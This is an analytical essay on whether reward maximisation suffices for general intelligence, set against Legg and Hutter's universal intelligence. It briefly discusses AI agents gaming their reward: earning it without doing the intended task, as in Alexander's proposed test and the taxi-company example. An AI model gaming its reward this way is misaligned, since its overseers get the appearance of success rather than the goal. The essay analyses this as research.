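Silver and colleagues anticipated the complaint, so they limited their hypothesis to abilities that the reward was not chosen to produce. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would support the hypothesis if it learned to talk because talking helped it collect more, but an agent rewarded for talking would not.

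The reply works for the hypothesis, but some of the supporting argument is close to a tautology. "Reward is enough" says that a learner which keeps improving its reward must eventually produce any ability that its environment repeatedly demands. This could hardly be false if an environment "demands" an ability only when agents can't keep improving without it. The argument also claims that the world demands roughly the same broad set of abilities for almost any reward we might choose, and that claim could be false.

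### Does the environment do the explaining?

We could put the pebble agent in a bare room with a lever that drops one pebble per pull. The reward is still +1 per pebble, but the best policy is now to pull the lever as fast as possible for ever. Since only the environment has changed, it seems odd to say that the reward produced the engineering and the persuasion.

Glukhov makes a version of this objection from economics. In some models of stock markets, the simulated traders have no intelligence, yet the market as a whole behaves quite realistically. He concludes that the rules of the market, not the traders, produce the complex result. This is a fair warning against inferring intelligence from complicated outcomes, but it has less force against Silver and colleagues, whose hypothesis is about what a single agent must be able to do to get the most reward. A trader with no intelligence would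 presumably lose money to one who understood the market.

Silver and colleagues grant that the environment shapes which abilities an agent acquires, but they say their question is which general objective could give rise to intelligence in all its forms. They note that human brains develop differently in different cultures but acquire sophisticated abilities in all of them.

So "reward is enough" is short for "reward is enough, given a rich environment", and the claim depends largely on what "rich" means. The single-reward definition therefore shares a problem with universal intelligence. Silver and colleagues have to say which environments are rich enough, just as Legg and Hutter had to choose weights for their environments. Silver and colleagues offer the natural world as the standard, which is reasonable, but they give no way to measure whether a particular simulation or job comes close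 to it in richness.

### Do people and animals maximise reward?

Silver and colleagues rely heavily on examples from nature. If human and animal intelligence didn't arise from maximising reward, their argument loses its best example of a general intelligence that did.

Glukhov argues that people don't maximise reward. The typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing, or even lose a little, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. Many criminals would earn more over their lives in honest work. In both cases, people commit to a course and stick to it despite contrary experience.

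A defender could reply that reward need not mean money. Perhaps the entrepreneur's brain rewards a sense of calling, and the criminal's brain rewards excitement or respect. Glukhov expected this reply and answers it well. If we can add whatever rewards would make the behaviour optimal, we can no longer say what the person is maximising or check whether they are maximising it, and the claim is trivial again. (He also denies that one number could combine such different motives, which is a dispute about the reward hypothesis.) To keep the claim from being trivial, a defender would have to identify the brain's reward signal independently of the person's behaviour, and then show that the behaviour follows it.

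It is hard to say exactly when a person receives a reward or punishment. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, asks whether someone who touches a hot stove is punished at the moment of contact, when the signal reaches the brain, or when the brain has interpreted it. He compares the idea that people are reward-maximising agents to Newtonian physics, a very useful approximation that turned out not to be literally true. If the idea were literally true, he says, Silver and colleagues' conjecture would follow trivially, because we would already have examples of reward-maximising agents with human intelligence.

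Evolution is also hard to describe as maximising one reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success can be seen as one reward signal that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. Learning from internal rewards such as pleasure and pain would then explain how a baby's brain becomes an adult's. Alexander objects that evolution doesn't give anyone rewards, and that it is unclear what the reward would be if it did. Twenty weak children may be worth less than three strong ones. A mutation that increases fertility but makes its carriers sensitive to heat may look like a success for many generations, until a heat wave kills all the descendants. Glukhov adds that much genetic change neither helps nor harms, and that evolution has no goal or direction.

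Some critics also call this view behaviourism, after the school of psychology that explained behaviour by histories of reward and punishment and lost influence partly because it neglected what goes on inside the mind. Silver and colleagues say their agents differ in that they can build and use internal states. Glukhov replies that even the radical behaviourist B. F. Skinner allowed for internal states but thought them secondary. He may be right about Skinner, but an agent that plans with a learned model of the world does much of what critics said behaviourism left out.

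These objections weaken the hypothesis as an explanation of natural intelligence, but they weaken it much less as a claim about machines, because an engineer can give a machine an explicit reward and an algorithm that pursues it, whether or not natural intelligence arose that way. Even if people are poor maximisers, a good maximiser might still have their abilities.

### Would imitation be enough?

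In 2021 Silver and colleagues considered whether something other than reward might produce general intelligence. They said that learning to predict gives an agent no principle for choosing actions. They accepted that imitating people does provide one, and allowed that one might imagine all human abilities emerging from enough human data, but they expected imitation to stay within what people already do. They thought a fixed set of data may only be enough for problems already largely solved in the data. They also doubted that modelling text alone would yield the full range of linguistic abilities, such as a salesperson's ability to adapt what they say to increase sales.

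Language models, which first learn to predict human text, became far more general than any agent that had learned from reward alone. Silver and Sutton acknowledged this in 2025, crediting language models with a "sweeping level of generality", from writing poetry and solving physics problems to diagnosing illnesses and summarising legal documents. They wrote that researchers had largely abandoned learning from experience because models trained on human data were so much more versatile.

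This counts against the hypothesis as a forecast of how machines would gain a wide range of abilities, but it doesn't refute it, since reward could be enough for general intelligence even if imitation were enough too. As of 2025, the widest range of abilities in any machine had come from copying people, and the examples of learning from a single reward were still mostly games. The 2021 remarks about fixed data are harder to judge. A language model can write a poem that appears nowhere in its data, but the data is full of poems, and whether the data "largely solves" the problem of writing a new one is a matter of judgement.

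Silver and Sutton now argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably can't take a system beyond people in many important areas, because new theorems and inventions are not in the data. They also say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. They also quote the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that a language model developed advanced problem-solving strategies on its own when given the right incentives.

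Both examples started from human data, so they don't isolate the effect of reward. They suggest that imitation is a very good way to get a learner started and that reward can then improve it. Combining the two would be a sensible way to build AI, but the 2021 conjecture is about learning purely by trial and error.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn over months or years from the consequences of their actions. They contrast two ways to train an assistant that suggests cake recipes. If an expert judges each recipe by reading it, the assistant will never discover a good cake that the expert wrongly thinks would be bad. The other way is to have people eat the cake and report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call this second kind of reward "grounded" because it measures what actually happened.

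They restate the single-reward idea more cautiously than before, writing that there is "an argument" that one reward signal may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence if an agent optimises it well enough. They then raise the objection that an agent pursuing one fixed signal doesn't look like a general-purpose assistant that users can direct. For example, an agent that is superb at collecting pebbles might have all the skills needed to teach Spanish but no reason to do so.

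Their solution is a reward that changes with the user's goal. If a user wants to get fitter, a neural network combines heart rate, sleep and daily steps into one number. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the number could come from exam results. The user's feedback corrects the network when it picks the wrong signals. In a footnote, they say we may see this as a single reward, the user's satisfaction, with the other signals serving it. We may equally see it as an agent that has to achieve many different goals, which is how Legg and Hutter defined intelligence.

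Both authors have since started companies. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, which adds that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect language models to make much more progress. Silver repeated in an April 2026 interview with WIRED that dependence on human data fundamentally limits language models, according to rustj's summary in *The Shape of the Ask*. Fortune (2026) reported that his company raised $1.1 billion that month at a valuation of $5 billion.

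Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. On the podcast episode Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he granted that language models had shown how much a system gains from methods that scale with computing power, but said that reliance on human knowledge would eventually hold them back. He called synthetic data, which developers generate by computer to supplement human text, "a big mistake", because a simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. When the interviewer brought up self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation, Javed answered that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators. Sutton does not object to giving an agent prior knowledge, though. He said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that future robots could start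 as copies of experienced ones.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

The most direct counterexample would be an agent that gets nearly all the available reward in a rich environment but lacks most of the abilities on the list. Glukhov mentions plants as a possible candidate. They make up more of the Earth's living matter than any other kind of organism, so by that measure they are the most successful at reproducing, yet they have no language and no social intelligence in the ordinary sense. A defender can reply that a plant's environment is not rich, because the body counts as part of the environment, and something that can't walk or speak would gain little from knowing where to go or what to say. This is plausible, but if a defender may call an environment poor whenever an unintelligent agent succeeds in it, no counterexample could ever refute the claim. For a fair test, both sides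 would have to agree in advance on what counts as rich.

They would also have to agree on what counts as maximising. Sutton argues on the podcast that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can act optimally in it. If so, there will never be a true maximiser to examine, and a defender can always say that an agent without language would have collected more reward with it. The useful version of the hypothesis is therefore that agents' abilities should become broader as they collect more reward in richer environments.

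Alexander proposes a test based on the idea that an AGI should be able to design reinforcement learning agents, since people can. In his test environment, an agent has a fixed number of keystrokes each round to write the code of a new agent, with a proof that the code works as one. The environment then measures how good the new agent is and gives the score as a reward. The number of keystrokes is fixed so that the designer can't gain more reward by quickly producing simple agents. For the score, Alexander suggests existing measures such as Legg and Veness's computable version of universal intelligence, so this test of the single-reward view would use a measure from the many-goals view.

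If agents learned to design good agents in this way, Alexander would count it as evidence for the conjecture. It would be fairly weak evidence, because the environment directly rewards the ability it is testing, and Silver and colleagues claim that abilities arise without direct reward. Alexander's reason for rewarding the ability directly is that a clever agent might otherwise earn the reward without designing anything. Persistent failure would be more informative. If people could design good agents, but no agent could learn to do so even when rewarded for it, then reward would not be enough for at least one human ability.

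Glukhov thinks an agent that optimises a reward might discover that it can protect a message from errors by sending everything three times, but that no such agent, however complex, could come up with block codes, because they are an invention and not an improvement on something that already exists. A block code adds a short summary that the receiver can use to repair errors. The best-known example protects four bits against any single error with three extra bits, whereas sending them three times takes eight extra. An agent that had never seen a block code and devised one because it needed to send messages with fewer bits would prove him wrong.

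Silver's own company may come closest to fully testing the conjecture. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for the investment firm Sequoia, which backs the company, describes a system that will learn everything from its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. If that produced a broadly capable agent, nobody could credit the result to human text. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it might be due to too little computing power, a poor algorithm or an environment that was too simple. It would count heavily against the conjecture only if the agents kept earning more reward in increasingly rich environments but remained specialists.

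## Can every goal be written as a reward?

An agent that maximises one reward can only have a goal that a reward can express. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward, which is a single number rather than a list of numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the single-reward definition leaves no goal out.

People can disagree about whether the reward hypothesis is true simply because they read "goals" or "well thought of" differently. Bowling and colleagues gave each phrase an exact meaning and then worked out which goals a reward can express.

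### The theorem

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. Because outcomes usually depend partly on chance, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the lottery over histories it produces is always at least as good as the other's. This definition covers both goals with a deadline and goals that never end.

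The reward has to be Markov, which means that it depends only on the latest observation and action. Later rewards may count for less, and the discount may vary with what has just happened. If t is a single step and h is whatever follows it, the utility u of the whole history is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t), a number between 0 and 1, is the discount on all later rewards. A reward expresses a goal if ranking all lotteries by expected utility gives the same order as the preferences.

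Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a goal, defined as a set of preferences, if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. When they do, an algorithm can construct the reward.

### The five axioms

The first four axioms come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Completeness requires that, for any two options, such as an apple and a banana, you either prefer one or don't mind which you get. Not minding is different from having no view. If you don't mind, adding a cent to the apple should make you choose it. But a judge who can't rank a just sentence against a merciful one may still be torn after the just sentence is made slightly more just. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* gives happiness and justice as values that may be incomparable in this way, and asks what currency we could use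 to measure a walk on the beach against breakfast. A reward can't leave such a pair unranked, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Transitivity requires that if you prefer apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, you also prefer apples to chocolate. The goal "do what most of the family wants" can break this axiom, although Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal could. Suppose Ann ranks holidays as beach, mountains, city; Ben as mountains, city, beach; and Cal as city, beach, mountains. Two of the three prefer the beach to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the beach. A travel agent with this goal would keep changing the booking, because most of the family would always prefer another holiday to the one chosen.

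Independence requires that mixing the same outcome into two options, with the same probability, doesn't change which one you prefer. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Limits on averages break this axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants as much profit as possible, provided that complaints average no more than one a day. Fast driving brings in $1,000 and two complaints a day, and careful driving brings in $400 and one complaint, so the company has to prefer careful driving. Now suppose a coin toss each morning keeps the taxis in the garage half the time. Fast driving then averages $500 and one complaint a day, and careful driving averages $200 and half a complaint. Both stay within the limit, so the company now prefers fast driving, even though the days in the garage are the same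 either way. The company could avoid the problem by putting a price on each complaint, but then it would have a different goal.

Continuity requires that if you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you like some lottery between an apple and chocolate exactly as much as a guaranteed banana. A goal that puts safety first violates this requirement. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that even the smallest chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. They prove that a goal of avoiding it first needs two numbers, which the agent compares in order of priority. The agent picks the option with the highest probability of safety and considers the expected reward only to break a tie.

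Few people have such a goal, since most of us accept the small risk of crossing a road to get better coffee. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priorities may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough if the environment is known and fixed. For example, suppose every route earns a reward between 0 and 100, before any penalty for an accident, and any two routes that differ in their chance of an accident differ by at least one in a thousand. A penalty of more than 100,000 for an accident then always puts the safest route first. The same penalty could fail in an environment where the difference is one in a million.

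Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom themselves and call it temporal γ-indifference. It limits how a first step can affect preferences over what comes next. They state it as indifference between two lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose any numbers, but in terms of utility it comes to this:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

The first step may shrink the difference between two futures, by the same factor for every pair, but it can't reverse which one you prefer. If you prefer pizza to salad for dinner, then under the axiom no lunch can make you prefer salad. Anyone who likes variety breaks this axiom, because a lunch of pizza makes them want salad for dinner.

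Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it rationally. That is a fair answer when people make mistakes, but a person can want variety, or a limit on average complaints, without making any mistake.

### Two rooms and two buttons

An agent that has to be consistent breaks the fifth axiom, just as one that likes variety does. Suppose there are two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button, and pressing either button sends the agent to the other room. The goal is to press the same colour in both rooms. If the agent's choice depends only on which room it is in, it has four possible policies, of which only red-red and blue-blue are acceptable.

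Suppose that some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies, red-red and blue-blue, optimal. Then red and blue must both be best choices in each room. An agent that follows red-blue or blue-red therefore makes a best choice in each room, so those policies are optimal too. No Markov reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the reverse of this example, in which the agent has to press a different button in each room. They also mention a grid on which the agent must always move in the same direction.

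It is also impossible to meet the weaker requirement that both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones. Suppose the rewards are 3 for red and 1 for blue in the left room, and 2 for red and 4 for blue in the right room. On each round trip, red-red and blue-blue earn 5 each, red-blue earns 7 and blue-red earns 3. The acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair each earn 10 in total. The totals are equal whatever the rewards are, because each pair of policies uses each of the four rewards exactly once. A fixed discount doesn't help, since it shrinks the later rewards equally in both totals.

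Goals that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a reward for a given goal in a given environment, or reports that none exists.

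A designer who just wants the agent to press matching buttons may be satisfied with a reward of 1 for every press of a red button, which will produce red-red. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state, because the designer can reward the actions that the policy takes.

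Skalse and Abate still think that a reward should rank all the policies correctly, because an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best one. If the red button in the right room is broken, for example, the agent can only achieve the goal by pressing blue in both rooms. But an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each press of red will press red on the left and blue on the right. The designer also had to know what the agent should do before writing the reward. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining a goal as a set of policies leaves the agent with little to work out.

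### Adding memory

We can repair the example by giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it presses the same colour as last time, and 0 otherwise. Red-red and blue-blue now get 1 on every press after the first, and the other two policies get nothing. This reward isn't Markov, because it depends on the last two presses. We could make it Markov again by showing the agent the colour of its last press, but the agent would then have to distinguish four situations instead of two.

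The same repair works for any goal that satisfies the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that the reward for each step can be the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. So the fifth axiom is needed only if the reward has to be Markov.

A reward that depends on history can require a lot of memory. If a goal depends on the last ten presses, there are 1,024 sequences to distinguish, and over a million if it depends on the last twenty. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that agents can reasonably learn from rewards that depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues add that such a reward may require a complete record of the past, and that both the agent and anyone watching it may be unable to compute the reward.

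Many goals depend on only a few facts about the past. A reward machine is a small program that tracks such facts and uses them to set the reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express the mirror-image version of the goal with two buttons. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches room A", can express it too. Temporal logic and Markov reward can each express some rankings of policies that the other can't. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out axioms for preferences that depend on the full history, as groundwork for replacing that history with a smaller state.

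Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as one of several languages for goals. In their view, a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences that the whole reward function expresses, just as a word has meaning only within a language. They list about a dozen alternatives, many of which can express more than Markov reward. Markov reward is attractive because an agent can easily calculate the value of each situation from the values of those that may follow.

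Even when a suitable reward exists, it is easy to write the wrong one. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. If getting faster earns a reward and getting slower carries no penalty, the best policy is to get slower and improve again, over and over. To prevent this, the penalty for getting slower has to be as large as the reward for getting faster.

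*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating reward functions. It argues that maximising reward makes an agent's solutions hard to interpret, and that there is no known way to break a game as big as *The Legend of Zelda* into manageable parts when rewards are rare. These are serious problems for anyone building an agent, but they don't refute the reward hypothesis, because a reward of 1 for finishing the game expresses the goal even if no agent can learn much from it.

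### Several objectives

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and so need a separate reward for each. An animal, for example, has to eat, drink, avoid pain and reproduce. Silver and colleagues' original paper had already offered an answer, that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", such as a score for a self-driving taxi that gains a point for each minute saved and loses five each time the taxi brakes hard.

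Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose the taxi can take one of three routes. The motorway scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the scenic road scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third route scores 4 for each. If the two weights add up to 1, the third route always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. No choice of weights will make the taxi take the third route, although a passenger who wants some speed and some comfort would choose it.

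But a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. At the end of each trip, the designer could give the taxi a reward equal to the lower of its two scores. The third route would then receive 4 and the other two 0. This reward gives the passenger what they want, but it depends on the whole trip, so the taxi or its designer has to keep a record of it.

Skalse and Abate prove that without such a record there is no way round the problem. If we begin with several Markov rewards and look for one Markov reward that ranks every policy in the same way, the only candidates are weighted sums. Apart from trivial cases, that excludes four natural goals:

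- making the lowest of several totals as high as possible
- meeting as many targets as possible
- maximising one total while keeping another above a minimum
- following strict priorities

Using several rewards can also solve the button problem. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a list of Markov rewards that characterises it. Two scores are enough for the two rooms. The first goes up by 1 when the agent presses red on the left and down by 1 when it presses red on the right, and the second does the opposite. If we accept a policy only when neither score is negative after a round trip, red-red and blue-blue pass and the other two policies fail.

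Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards help an agent adapt. A taxi that receives separate scores for speed and comfort can learn about both from the start and adjust almost at once when a passenger's priorities change. If it receives only a combined score, it has to learn again, because it can't tell how much of the score came from each. Faster adaptation is a good reason for engineers to keep rewards separate, but it doesn't show that a single reward can't express each goal. Even an agent with many rewards has to make choices, and if those choices satisfy the first four axioms, one reward that depends on the history can describe them all.

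Their argument from biology is weaker. They say that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), although sceptical of the reward hypothesis, argues that having many drives is not enough to refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, which can depend on how hungry the animal is. The paper argues that the difficulty comes from drives that set a minimum, which can break independence and continuity in the same way as the taxi company's limit on complaints. It also cites evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry different signals rather than one common reward. This is evidence about how brains compute, and a single reward might still describe what the animal is trying to achieve.

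### Risk

Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually explain this by assuming that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that we can't build this assumption into a Markov reward if the discount factor is fixed and at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If a new Markov reward ranks all histories in the same order as the old one, its totals can differ from the old totals only by a change of scale and a constant. The standard formulas for risk aversion all change the totals in other ways.

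Bowling and colleagues use an example to show why memory matters. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes variation strongly enough, it should choose the opposite of what it got the first time, so that its total is always 1. A Markov reward can't produce this behaviour, because the right choice depends on what the agent received earlier.

Some risk-averse goals do have a Markov reward if the discount can vary. Suppose earning n dollars has a utility of 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the first dollar is worth a half, the second a quarter, and so on. One dollar for certain has a utility of 0.5, while an even chance of two dollars or nothing has an expected utility of only 0.375. We can express this goal by giving the agent a reward of 0.5 for each dollar and halving the value of all rewards that come after it. Two dollars are then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5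 = 0.75, which matches their utility. Skalse and Abate's result doesn't cover this case because they keep the discount fixed.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* attributes the problem to a different axiom, independence, and cites a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Both options include an 89% chance of $1 million. If we replace that shared part with nothing, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people now choose the $5 million gamble. This switch violates independence, because the part we replaced was the same in both options.

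Both diagnoses can be right, because people avoid risk for different reasons. If your second million is worth less to you than your first, you can still satisfy independence, and a reward that depends on your history can express your goal. If you value certainty for its own sake, as people seem to in Allais's puzzle, you violate independence and no reward can express your goal.

### What could have happened

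"Always be able to return to the start" is a reasonable instruction for a robot, which can obey it without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal because they depend on what is possible as well as what happens. Suppose two robots walk through identical doors, see the same things and never turn round, but one door silently locks behind its robot. Only the other robot has obeyed the instruction, even though their histories are the same.

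The five axioms don't cover this goal, because Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal consists of preferences over histories, and this one depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies in the same way as a modal goal. For example, a designer who knows which doors lock can penalise the robot for going through them. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the goal only appears to depend on what is possible. Modal goals matter for safety because a robot that stays away from places where an accident could easily happen has some protection against errors in the simulation it was trained in.

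### What a failure means for the two definitions

The goal with the two buttons refutes Sutton's hypothesis if the reward has to be Markov and a goal is any ranking of what an agent might do. Legg and Hutter's formula also encodes goals as rewards, but it can include this goal. Their environments are programs that can keep track of everything the agent has done, so an environment can reward pressing the same colour twice. Silver and colleagues don't require their single reward to depend only on the latest step either.

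Modal goals are also less of a problem than they seem, because both definitions only need some reward that expresses the goal in a given environment. Legg and Hutter's measure gives each environment its own reward, and the single-reward definition has only one environment. Whoever writes the reward may still have to know the environment very well.

Goals that break one of the first four axioms are a real problem for both Legg and Hutter's formula and agents that maximise a single reward. An agent might run the taxi company exactly as its owner wants, making the highest profit possible within the limit on average complaints. No reward ranks every way of running the company as the owner does, so the formula can't fully measure the agent's success. An agent that maximises a single reward can't have the owner's goal at all. It could still run the company well if the owner's approval earned it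 reward, but it would keep complaints down only as far as the approval depended on doing so.

The informal many-goals definition, "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on rewards. A tester could check the company's complaints and profit separately after a year. If two values are incomparable, the tester could still give the agent credit for avoiding any option that was worse on both. But the tester might then be unable to say which of two agents had done better, and without such comparisons the definition can't give every agent a score.

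## When do the two definitions disagree about the same system?

We could describe the casino with a hundred games as many environments or as one. The same is true of the infinitely many environments in Legg and Hutter's formula. If we combine those environments into one lottery, an agent's expected reward from it is exactly its universal intelligence.

### Many environments in one lottery

Suppose a lottery picks one environment at random, each with probability equal to its weight in the formula, 2^(−K). The agent then spends its whole life in that environment without being told which one was picked. We can treat the lottery and everything that might follow from it as one large environment with one reward.

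To find the agent's expected reward, we multiply its value in each environment by the chance of drawing that environment, and add up the results:

expected reward = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) = Υ(π)

Leike and Hutter write that a policy's intelligence corresponds to the value it achieves in the weighted mixture of all environments. The formula scores a single policy, and the agent following it isn't told which environment has been drawn from the mixture, so it has to work that out from experience.

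The weights also have to work as probabilities. They never add up to more than 1, but when they add up to less, the lottery must sometimes draw a blank that gives no reward. Leike and Hutter allow a similar shortfall within an environment, and say it can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies.

We can check the result with the generalist from the three-environment example. On the first reference machine, A had a weight of 1/4, B of 1/8 and C of 1/32, so 32 draws of the lottery produce on average A eight times, B four times, C once and a blank 19 times. The generalist earns 0.6 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.4 in C, for a total of 4.8 + 2.4 + 0.4 = 7.6, or 0.2375 per draw. This rounds to 0.238, its universal intelligence. The blanks lower every agent's average by the same factor, so they don't affect the ranking.

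AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, is by definition an optimal policy for the lottery over all environments. It therefore also perfectly maximises one reward in one environment.

Legg and Hutter count only environments whose probabilities a program can calculate exactly, which excludes the lottery. Leike and Hutter use a slightly larger class, which also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. The lottery belongs to this class, so it is one of the environments it might draw.

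The lottery also fits Legg and Hutter's remark that the agent's goal is fixed in a narrow sense and flexible in a broad one, because the agent always seeks more reward but the draw determines what earns it.

The scores are equal only if the lottery draws one environment per life. If it drew a new environment every morning and the agent kept its memories, the agent could use on Tuesday what it had learned on Monday, and its average reward could rise above its universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted to prevent something like this in a practical test, so they said that a tester who went through the environments in order would have to reset the agent each time, or it could learn the order. Silver and colleagues' squirrel is never reset and has to carry its learning from one situation to the next. Legg and Veness consider a compromise in which agents may train on sample environments before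 the test. They expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to do well under those conditions whatever the reference machine.

Even with one draw per life, the two definitions can disagree about a system when only one world counts, when someone gives it a new goal, or when it earns its reward without achieving the goal that the reward was meant to represent.

### When only one world counts

Suppose the agents live in C, and A and B are worlds that could have existed but don't. The specialist earns 1.0 in C and the generalist earns 0.4, so the specialist is much better at maximising reward. With the first machine's weights, the generalist still scores higher on universal intelligence, 0.238 to 0.069, because nearly all of the generalist's score comes from A and B, which neither agent will ever visit.

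The specialist can win even if C isn't the only possible world. If the agents live in C with probability p, and otherwise in A or B, the specialist can expect 0.1 + 0.9p and the generalist 0.6 − 0.2p. The specialist is ahead whenever p is more than 5/11, or about 45%.

A tester can therefore reduce this disagreement by changing the weights. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should closely resemble the structure of the real world. The measure would then simulate reality, with each challenge as likely as it is in life. If the tester gave all the weight to one world, the score would be the agent's reward in that world.

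Silver and colleagues could reply that C has to be a rich world, and that they wouldn't call the specialist generally intelligent either if C is only chess. The definitions really disagree only if a narrow agent earns more reward than a versatile one in a rich world. Suppose a trading program earns $100 million a year by reacting to prices, while a versatile assistant that can negotiate, teach and manage a shop earns $1 million. Both operate in the real world, and money is the reward for both. If we rank them by reward, the trading program comes first.

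The single-reward definition seems more convincing as a description of a perfect agent than as a way to compare imperfect ones. Silver and colleagues might say that a true maximiser would also read the news, talk to company directors and earn more than either system. That is plausible, but it doesn't help us rank the two systems we have.

Legg and Hutter noticed a similar problem when considering intelligence tests for animals. They wrote that if we measured success by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Bacteria live in the same natural world as we do, which Silver and colleagues offered as their standard for a rich environment.

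In a single world, an agent can also earn more for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If one copy of the trading program starts with $1 million and another with $1 billion, the second will probably earn far more. Universal intelligence gives both copies the same score, because they have the same policy and the money is part of the environment. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes a person inside a robot with superhuman strength and speed. The person can solve more problems than before, but we wouldn't say they had become more intelligent.

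### When someone changes the goal

In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, suppose the house pays for right guesses in the first 50 rounds and for wrong guesses in the next 50. A player who always guesses "one" earns $25 on average in each half, because "one" is wrong as often as it is right. A player who notices the change can switch to guessing "none", which is wrong three times in four, and raise their average earnings in the second half to as much as $37.50.

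If the house never changes the rule, both players guess "one" throughout and earn $50 on average, so a tester who looks only at their reward in that game has no reason to prefer either. Universal intelligence counts reward in every computable version of the game, including the one with the fixed rule and the one in which the rule changes after 50 rounds. The player who can adapt therefore gets a higher score, even if the house they actually play in never changes the rule.

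The single-reward definition covers changes inside the agent's one world. If the sea washes away the beach, the pebble-collecting agent has to find pebbles elsewhere, and its reward will show how well it copes. But that reward doesn't measure how well the agent would do if someone paid it to teach Spanish instead. Only the many-goals definition gives weight to goals that the agent will never have.

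The difference disappears again if the single reward is the user's satisfaction, as it could be for Silver and Sutton's assistants, because every new request is then a change in the agent's environment.

Whether unused goals should count depends on why we want to know how intelligent a system is. Someone who buys a general assistant doesn't know what they will ask of it next year, so they have good reason to care how it would handle goals it hasn't yet been given. A factory owner who needs one machine for one job has much less reason to care. The owner may be right to buy a specialised machine, but it would be odd to call that machine more generally intelligent as a result.

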